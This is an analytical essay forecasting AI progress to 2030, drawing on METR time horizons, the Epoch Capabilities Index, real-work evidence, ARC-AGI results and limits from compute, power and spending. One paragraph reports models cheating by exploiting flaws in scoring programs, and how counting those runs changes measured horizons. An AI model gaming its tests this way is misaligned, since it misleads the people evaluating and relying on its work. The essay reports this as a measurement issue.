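A year-long task is also different from a year of somebody's work. METR counts only tasks that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Many jobs consist largely of short tasks, and AI might take over much of such a job long before it can finish a year-long project. Other jobs depend on dealing with people and deciding what needs doing, which a time horizon on well-specified tasks doesn't measure.

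### The case for a faster-than-exponential curve

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives a common reason: finishing a task of several weeks takes planning and the ability to notice and fix one's own mistakes, and once AI has those skills, it should need few new ones for tasks of several months.

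The definition of a horizon gives another reason why growth might be faster than exponential. If AI eventually does as well as people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve is still finite at any given date, so anyone who expects AI to match people at every length by some date must expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially before then.

The forecast date is much earlier if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months, which is less than 40 for any n. If each takes 20% less, the limit is 20 months. The table shows how many months it would take to reach a task length of one working year from three starting points.

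| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 | 21 | 16 |
| 3.1 hours | 37 | 25 | 18 |
| 10 minutes | 54 | 30 | 19 |

If the doubling time stays constant, starting from ten minutes instead of 16 hours adds over two years. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, it adds only three months. METR's carefully measured starting value then barely affects the date, which depends on the current doubling time and how quickly doublings shorten. Nobody has a good measurement of how quickly they shorten, so a forecaster's choice of 20% largely determines the date.

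One reader of Todd's article objected that a junior developer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks doesn't thereby become as good as a senior developer at guiding a large project over several years. The longer projects seem to require additional skills. This is a good objection, although AI may not find the same things hard as people do.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the length of tasks AI can complete is growing faster than exponentially. METR fitted several curves to data from models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Since then the doubling time has fallen, which could be the start of a continuous acceleration or a single shift to a faster steady rate.

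*AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the curve. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about one hour in February 2026, still well short of the curve. But Mythos Preview reached three or four hours by April, so the curve was then only about four months early. The gap has since widened. According to Naam, the curve predicted that AI would complete tasks that take people months by November 2026, and no published measurement of the 80% horizon is close to that.

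According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. That includes human time, as Fithian's flat stretch shows. If two-month tasks are barely harder for AI than one-month tasks, the horizon will rise sharply even while AI improves at a constant pace. That would still bring year-long tasks within reach sooner, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI research had sped up.

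### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026 the leading models could do nearly every task in METR's set, and its *Progress Report* (2026) called the set "now nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so results on a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR describes any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

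The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

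A model's measured horizon also depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Counting these runs as failures gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. At four months per doubling, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The lower figure makes more sense for forecasting useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests. But it may understate what the model could have done if it had attempted those tasks without cheating.

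The human completion times are also unreliable, especially for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

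That goes too far, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. A bias matters more when it grows with the length of the task. If METR's estimates are accurate at one hour but three times too high at 20 hours, some of the recent growth isn't real. With so few measured times at the long end, nobody can rule this out. This is a reason to distrust the 89-day figure, which depends on the most recent models, but it can't account for growth from minutes to many hours.

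The tasks METR added in November 2026 should help, because they take people far longer than the earlier ones. For a while, the new values will be only roughly comparable with the old ones, as the January change to the tasks showed.

### A second measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so it can't measure how much the best models have improved. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best predict all the known scores. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can be placed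 on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Since about April 2024, the best score has risen by around 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures at around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the acceleration may cover fewer skills than it appears to, because the measures focus heavily on maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results to train models.

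The index agrees well with METR's doubling times. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year therefore implies a doubling every four months, and the earlier pace of about eight points a year implies one every seven and a half months, close to METR's long-run figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule comes from the same models that METR measured. Both measures also draw much of their material from programming, so they could easily be wrong in the same way about other kinds of work.

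The index shows little sign that progress among public models sped up again in 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These differences are small enough that the choice of starting model could account for them.

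Mythos Preview at first looked like a break from the trend. Todd estimated that it represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the index, but outside estimates using the public version put it on trend. He suggested that the jump might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. He calculated that a similar jump on METR's tasks would give an 80% horizon of about six hours, but Mythos Preview reached three or four.

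Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks unreleased models are evidence against that reading, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found faster progress inside Anthropic. But the public data through September 2026 support extending the trend at its post-2024 pace and don't yet require a faster one.

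### Which horizon would be transformative?

No task length defines transformative AI. Forecasters chose a working year because it is a round number and seems comparable to a job, but other choices give very different dates. If the task length starts at 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every four months, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by about mid-2027 and ten-year tasks by late 2029. If it doubles every seven months, AI would reach those lengths in spring 2028 and spring 2032.

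The success rate matters just as much. A company can use a programmer who fails half the time if the work is easy to check, but it would want a far higher success rate from an AI running a power station. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. The curve from the first section allows a rough estimate. With its slope set by GPT-5's two published horizons, it puts the model's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, some eight doublings below its 50% horizon. If the gap stayed that wide, 99% reliability on tasks of any given length would arrive nearly three years after 50% reliability at the fast doubling rate, and almost five years after it at the slow one. A logistic curve may fit badly so far from the data, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.

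METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, but the absolute horizons differed. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's needs 6.6 doublings to reach software's current level, which would take a little over two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow rate. A forecast date for year-long programming tasks is therefore too early for all remote work, unless AI that programs well speeds up progress in other fields.

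Some abilities may not have a useful horizon. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. A person might design such a test in a few days, which is well within the horizon of the same generation of models on checkable work. Horizons are also much shorter on OpenAI's own research tasks, where its agents succeeded on 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

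When the first METR paper came out, many readers took it to predict AGI within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the paper provided little information about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons have doubled faster since then, which weakens the second claim, but the first still holds. Horizons are best suited to forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, because its work most resembles METR's tasks. Even then, a forecaster has to judge how long a horizon is enough, and at what reliability.

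## Whether test results carry over to real work

Time horizons help forecast transformative AI only if AI that can finish METR's tasks can also do the work employers pay for. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. Most work comes with neither, so by 2030 AI might pass programming tests that would take a person a year and still fail at many ordinary jobs.

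### What a scoring program leaves out

A programmer asked to speed up a function without changing its output can find everything they need in the instructions, and a program can check the answer in seconds. If a manager instead asks the programmer to find out why customers give up at the checkout page and do something about it, the programmer has to learn which explanations colleagues have already ruled out, settle on a goal, persuade others to accept it, and decide when the page is good enough. Both jobs might take a day, which would make them equally long on METR's scale.

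METR's researchers know this, and Witkin quotes their list of differences between their tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be. None of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents, and few require conserving a scarce resource or carry serious consequences for a single mistake. Lee adds that goals at work may change partway through a job, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

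AI is also likely to be unusually good at the kinds of tasks used in tests, because the easiest tasks to put in a benchmark are also the easiest to train on. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Test scores can therefore rise faster than general ability.

Even in programming, passing the tests isn't quite the same as doing the job. METR found that the people who run open-source projects would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

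Some newer tests are closer to office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks. The AI has to gather what it needs from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

That sounds worse than it is, since a model that meets each of 30 independent criteria 90% of the time will meet all 30 only 4% of the time. But strict marking can't explain why no model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks. Weak models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while strong ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could only have found by combining several sources.

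METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. Models failed to design a useful test of AI and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and that researchers need to do much more work of this kind. But most people would also fail to design a test that METR's staff would want to use. A single round of results can show that AI is worse at judgement than at coding, but not how quickly it is improving.

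### Tasks from inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these figures to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were roughly six and nine hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long. He concluded that the well-known charts badly misrepresent what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

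METR had expected part of this gap, because people who know a project may work up to ten times faster than the newcomers it timed. If familiarity with the project explains a factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings, but if it explains a factor of three, the gap is nearly four doublings. The benchmark figure is also an estimate, which Naam derived from Epoch Capabilities Index scores.

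If AI time horizons are shorter on real work than on tests but grow at the same rate, a forecast based on the tests is delayed by a fixed amount. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 20 months if horizons double every four months and 35 months if they double every seven. Slower growth on real work would be much more serious, because the gap would widen every year.

OpenAI's data allow a rough check. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In its September 2026 post, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November update gives these rates for agents working on their own:

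| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's logistic curve to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. With only two data points for each month, these estimates are rough, especially the 80% values, which lie far outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest that Naam is right about slow growth at 80% success, but that his conclusion doesn't extend to 50%.

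The curve may be flat partly because some requests fail for reasons that have little to do with length. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools an agent depends on may break. If 15% of requests were bound to fail, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as the one for March, these failures would make the 80% horizon appear to be a quarter of its true length. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for such failures and found that his conclusions changed little, but nobody knows exactly how common the failures are.

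Starting from the fitted values for OpenAI's tasks gives later dates for a working year of 2,000 hours than starting from METR's benchmark:

| Horizon in October 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success: 2.2 hours | 9.8 | early 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 80% success: 16 minutes | 12.9 | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

Only the first of these dates falls before the end of 2030, although the five-month doubling time from OpenAI's own data would give November 2030 for 50% success. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it seems to have grown since March, it would take about twenty years to reach a working year. A forecaster who expects transformative AI within four years therefore has to argue either that 50% success is enough or that reliability will start to improve faster. The estimated times are for the kind of work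 OpenAI does, so a year of that work may be harder to reach than a year on METR's scale.

The tasks also changed between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing to delegate different tasks. Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks on which agents fail, which would raise the rates without any gain in ability. They may also have grown confident and delegated vaguer, harder work, in which case the rates understate the gain. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove either effect.

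Success varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

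Agents did better at communication than at coding, even though code is much easier to test than a memo is to score. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI succeeds wherever a program can check the answer. One explanation is that the classifier rates writing leniently. Another is that working code has to fit into a large system with many undocumented requirements, while a memo only has to satisfy its reader. In that case, how much an agent needs to know about its surroundings may matter more than whether anyone can score its work.

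### Developers in a randomised trial

In early 2025 METR tested AI on real work by having 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well. It randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them faster.

These developers knew things about their projects that no instructions contained, so checking and correcting the AI's work could easily take longer than doing the work themselves. That could outweigh the help one might have expected from the leading models of the time, which had a time horizon of about an hour, on tasks that took a couple of hours on average.

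Those models are now old. In its follow-up, METR found signs that newer ones speed developers up considerably, but also concluded that the trial's design had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

Such choices can hide a large effect. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer submits only the other five tasks to the trial, METR will measure no saving.

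Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is a poor measure of how much they get done in a day. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested, and it is changing its methods.

The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026, but it is still good evidence that benchmark scores, and even users' own impressions, can be misleading about how much AI helps at work.

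### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that is harder to score against a set answer. The agents got research questions from unpublished papers, so they could not have learned the answers in training. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies.

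Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Leading AI conferences reject most of the papers that human researchers submit, so a rejection doesn't show that a result is below the usual human standard. But the split between engineering and research matches what OpenAI's staff report. According to TechRadar, their agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

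The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tested agents on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. With 82 improvements, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that by then a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then tried to improve on the volunteers' version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs.

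GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement distinguishable from random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR calculated the budget below which an AI would achieve larger gains than a person given the same amount. For the six models, this budget ranged from $0 to $3,300.

This project can be scored automatically with a timer, but it was still hard for AI, so automatic scoring alone doesn't make a task easy. Volunteers had already found the obvious improvements, and two of the most active told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Newer models did better than older ones on this project too.

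### Is an ability missing?

There are two ways to interpret this evidence. AI may simply be further behind on messy work than on tests, in which case it will catch up after a few more doublings. Or it may lack an ability that more training of the current kind won't provide, as critics of compute-based forecasts suspect.

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the missing ability was continual learning. A new employee is often of little use for months and becomes valuable by learning how the company works, what colleagues prefer and which mistakes to avoid. A language model starts each session with the same fixed parameters. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but Patel thought notes would preserve only a small part of what a person learns by practice. His median estimate for when AI would learn on the job as well as a person was 2032.

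His argument fits the trial well, since METR's developers had the kind of knowledge that he thought models couldn't build up. It is weaker as an argument for a long delay. A company could retrain its model often, or keep records detailed enough that the model wouldn't need to change. Some jobs also don't depend heavily on local knowledge.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving programme, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI still lacked several things, including continual learning, and he stressed reliability. In his experience with self-driving, raising reliability from 90% to 99% took about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, so an impressive demonstration could come many years before a usable product. By January 2026 he reported that agents were now writing about 80% of his code, with him correcting it. That shows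 how quickly AI can become useful under supervision, but it doesn't refute his point about the reliability needed for work that nobody checks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also stressed reliability in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responding to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview by pointing out that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He added that many recent gains probably came from code interpreters, checking programs and other tools around the model, not from making the model larger. If so, forecasts that count only training compute omit an important cause of progress. But employers don't care whether an ability comes from the model or a tool, and developers can keep improving both.

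Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, goes further and rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. He still held this view in September 2026. He thinks that text contains too little of what a child learns by watching and acting, and that AI needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves. He has also given a mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of going irrecoverably wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps is:

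P(success) = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 0.1% chance (e) of going irrecoverably wrong, a model completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. The argument is weak in assuming that errors are irrecoverable, because models now often notice their mistakes and go back. A constant risk per step would also make the 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it was over five times as long, and on OpenAI's internal tasks it is about eight times as long. Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts, which suggests that AI can do some long tasks well and others hardly at all. LeCun's argument about the physical world is harder to test with this evidence, and it matters most for milestones that include physical work.

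### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on new ideas

The most detailed argument that something is missing comes from *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate between two AI safety researchers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen questioned why Abram Demski thought there was about a 50% chance that a rapidly self-improving general intelligence would exist by 2029.

Tsvi argues that a powerful mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, testing each design by how well a creature learned over a lifetime. People have found only a few. He thinks the abilities of language models are weak evidence that people will soon find the rest, because models need far more data than people do and perform poorly on problems unlike those in their training. A person who knew everything a language model knows could do much more with that knowledge.

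Tsvi also distinguishes between copying an idea and arriving at it independently. A child works out what a chair is before attaching the word to it, whereas models mostly take over concepts that people have already formed. Those who expect AGI soon must think either that models will gain this ability or that they won't need it, and Tsvi asks what justifies either belief.

Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi replied that models learn from data people have produced, so stopping somewhere in the human range would be no coincidence. Demski accepted this and gave a different reason to expect further progress: developers had already changed their methods twice when they needed to.

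Each change raised the limit on what training could achieve. A model trained to imitate text can at best match what people write. Training on people's ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is higher because judging an answer is easier than producing one. Training on problems with checkable answers removes the need for a human judge. Demski expected more changes like these.

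Mateusz, who attended an earlier live debate between the two, objected that there would always be another weakness nobody had thought of. Demski answered that AI developers can try again whenever they fail, and that they don't need to fix every weakness themselves. If AI gets good enough at AI research, it can help fix the rest, so the remaining weaknesses need not delay an intelligence explosion.

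Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, which suggests that language models don't inherently need huge amounts of data. But GPT-2 was a weak model, and the result doesn't show that the same approach would work for a strong one.

Demski's answer about AI research depends on whether models can produce new research ideas, and there is now some evidence on that. Infobae reports that the researchers who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still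 credited people with every idea they named.

In METR's speed contest, the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. Together these reports count against a strict claim that models can't contribute new ideas, but they also show that people still supplied most of the important ones in late 2026. Tsvi and Demski disagree mainly about whether these small contributions will grow with further training, and four years of steady improvement on checkable tasks can't settle that.

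### The record of the ARC-AGI tests

Claims that AI lacks an ability are easier to judge when there is a test for it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how well AI adapts to problems it hasn't practised. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which most people find easy. Chollet argued that language models mainly retrieved memorised patterns and that making them larger would not enable them to adapt to new problems. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

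| Test | Ability it targets | Score early on | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Inferring a new rule from a few examples | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024); 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combining several rules and applying them in context | 4% (o3, 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring an unfamiliar game and discovering its goal | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

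AI took more than five years to do well on the first test, about eleven months on the second, and six months to pass 60% on the third. A score near zero did not mean that the ability was decades away on any of the three tests, and by 2026 the wait was only months.

Chollet was partly right about the first test. Five years of larger language models hardly raised the score, and o3 succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. A sceptic who correctly says that scaling alone won't produce an ability can therefore still be wrong about when it will arrive, because developers may find another method. This supports Demski's reply about changing methods.

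Scores on the third test also depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Much of what looked like a missing ability was apparently difficulty keeping track of information. This is some reason to doubt that continual learning needs a fundamental breakthrough, although keeping track of a game is far easier than learning a job over several months.

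But a program can check the answers to all three tests, and AI improves fastest on problems of that kind. The foundation did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. A month after that near-perfect score, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The ARC-AGI record gives good reason to expect AI to overcome a weakness soon after somebody builds a test for it, but much less reason to expect this for abilities nobody yet knows how to score, such as judging which project is worth a year's work.

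## Whether chips, power, money and data can keep growing to 2030

The trends in benchmark scores and task lengths come from years when AI companies trained each new generation of models with several times as much computing power as the last. Anyone who extends those trends to 2030 assumes companies can keep doing this. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by 625.

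Sevilla et al. (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined four possible limits on the growth of training runs: shortages of electric power, chips or training data, and the "latency wall", a limit on the size of a run caused by unavoidable delays in the calculations. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, would likely be feasible by 2030. The largest publicly known run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would require growth of only about 3x a year from there. At 5x a year, the largest run would be about sixteen times the size the study called feasible.

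A later study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It projected that the largest models that year would take about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025.

### A growing share of the world's chips

Training runs have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips because each run uses only a small part of that supply, about 2.5% in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. According to newer Epoch AI figures, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6x in 2023. If training runs grow 5x a year while supply grows 2.5x, each run's share doubles every year. Starting from 2.5%, a run would need every AI chip in the world after a little over five years, around the end of 2030.

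Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. If both companies kept growing that much faster than the world, their joint share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Their growth would have to slow towards the industry's pace well before they were using all the world's AI compute.

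Spending on compute shows little sign of slowing yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth in the supply of new chips may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

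### Sites and electricity

A large training run also needs a site to house its chips. The usual unit for comparing sites is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. In September 2024 the largest site, xAI's Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and by May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had that of 760,000. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year. The largest planned site on its list, Meta's Hyperion, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. The trend would put the largest site at about 5.2 million by then, so the announced plans are three or four months behind the trend.

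Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger sites take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and the largest sites can take longer. A company that has to wait three years must commit its money before it knows whether the current generation of models will be profitable. The article's example was Hyperion, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. The newer list has Hyperion taking the record two years sooner, so Meta seems to have shortened the planned wait.

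Electricity is the other difficulty with large sites. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading site in June 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. It thought power was more likely to be an obstacle than chips or capital. Epoch AI also reports that its study with the electricity research institute EPRI gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs of 2030. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, for a time the world's largest, has about 1.1 gigawatts. Getting from there to the EPRI range by 2030 would take growth of 1.4x to 2x a year.

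The main difficulty with power is getting several gigawatts to one place quickly, though companies can ease this by spreading a training run over several sites. Total demand is less of a problem, since Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use only about 1% to 2% of the world's electricity in 2030. Power therefore looks more likely to delay large runs by months or a year than to prevent them before 2030.

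### Chips and memory

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In 2025 Benjamin Todd judged that TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips as it did then, because it still used most of its best capacity for mobile phones. He thought making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.

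Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, held back AI chip output in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory matters most for AI agents because they repeatedly consult a long record of what they have read and done, so their chips spend much of the time moving data instead of calculating.

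Supply can still rise quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. But demand has risen faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4x a year, while the amount of text models process grows about 10x. Todd noted that the price of renting an AI chip rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% a year.

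Chips that are running models for customers can't be used for training, so high demand can hold back the next training run. But the revenue pays for more chips, which can help later runs.

### What four more years would cost

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment (capital spending) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, most of it on chips and data centres.

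If the figure for 2026 is $725 billion and it grows 77% a year, it would reach $725 billion × 1.77^4, or about $7.1 trillion, by 2030. That growth rate is between the 70% that Epoch AI gives for recent years and the 84% for the latest quarter. The last column uses Epoch AI's approximation that $1 trillion is about 3% of US national output.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of US output at its 2026 size |
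|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 21% |

It would also be about 7% of world output. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts the combined revenue of seven large technology companies, including these four, at $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 20.5% in a year. That is $2.6 trillion a year, and four more years of the same growth would raise it to $5.4 trillion, which is less than the four companies alone would then be spending on equipment.

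This could only happen if AI had already made the economy much larger, as Epoch AI also concludes. A forecaster therefore can't use the spending trend to 2030 as evidence that AI will transform the economy at the end of that period, because the last two or three years of the trend depend on the transformation having already begun.

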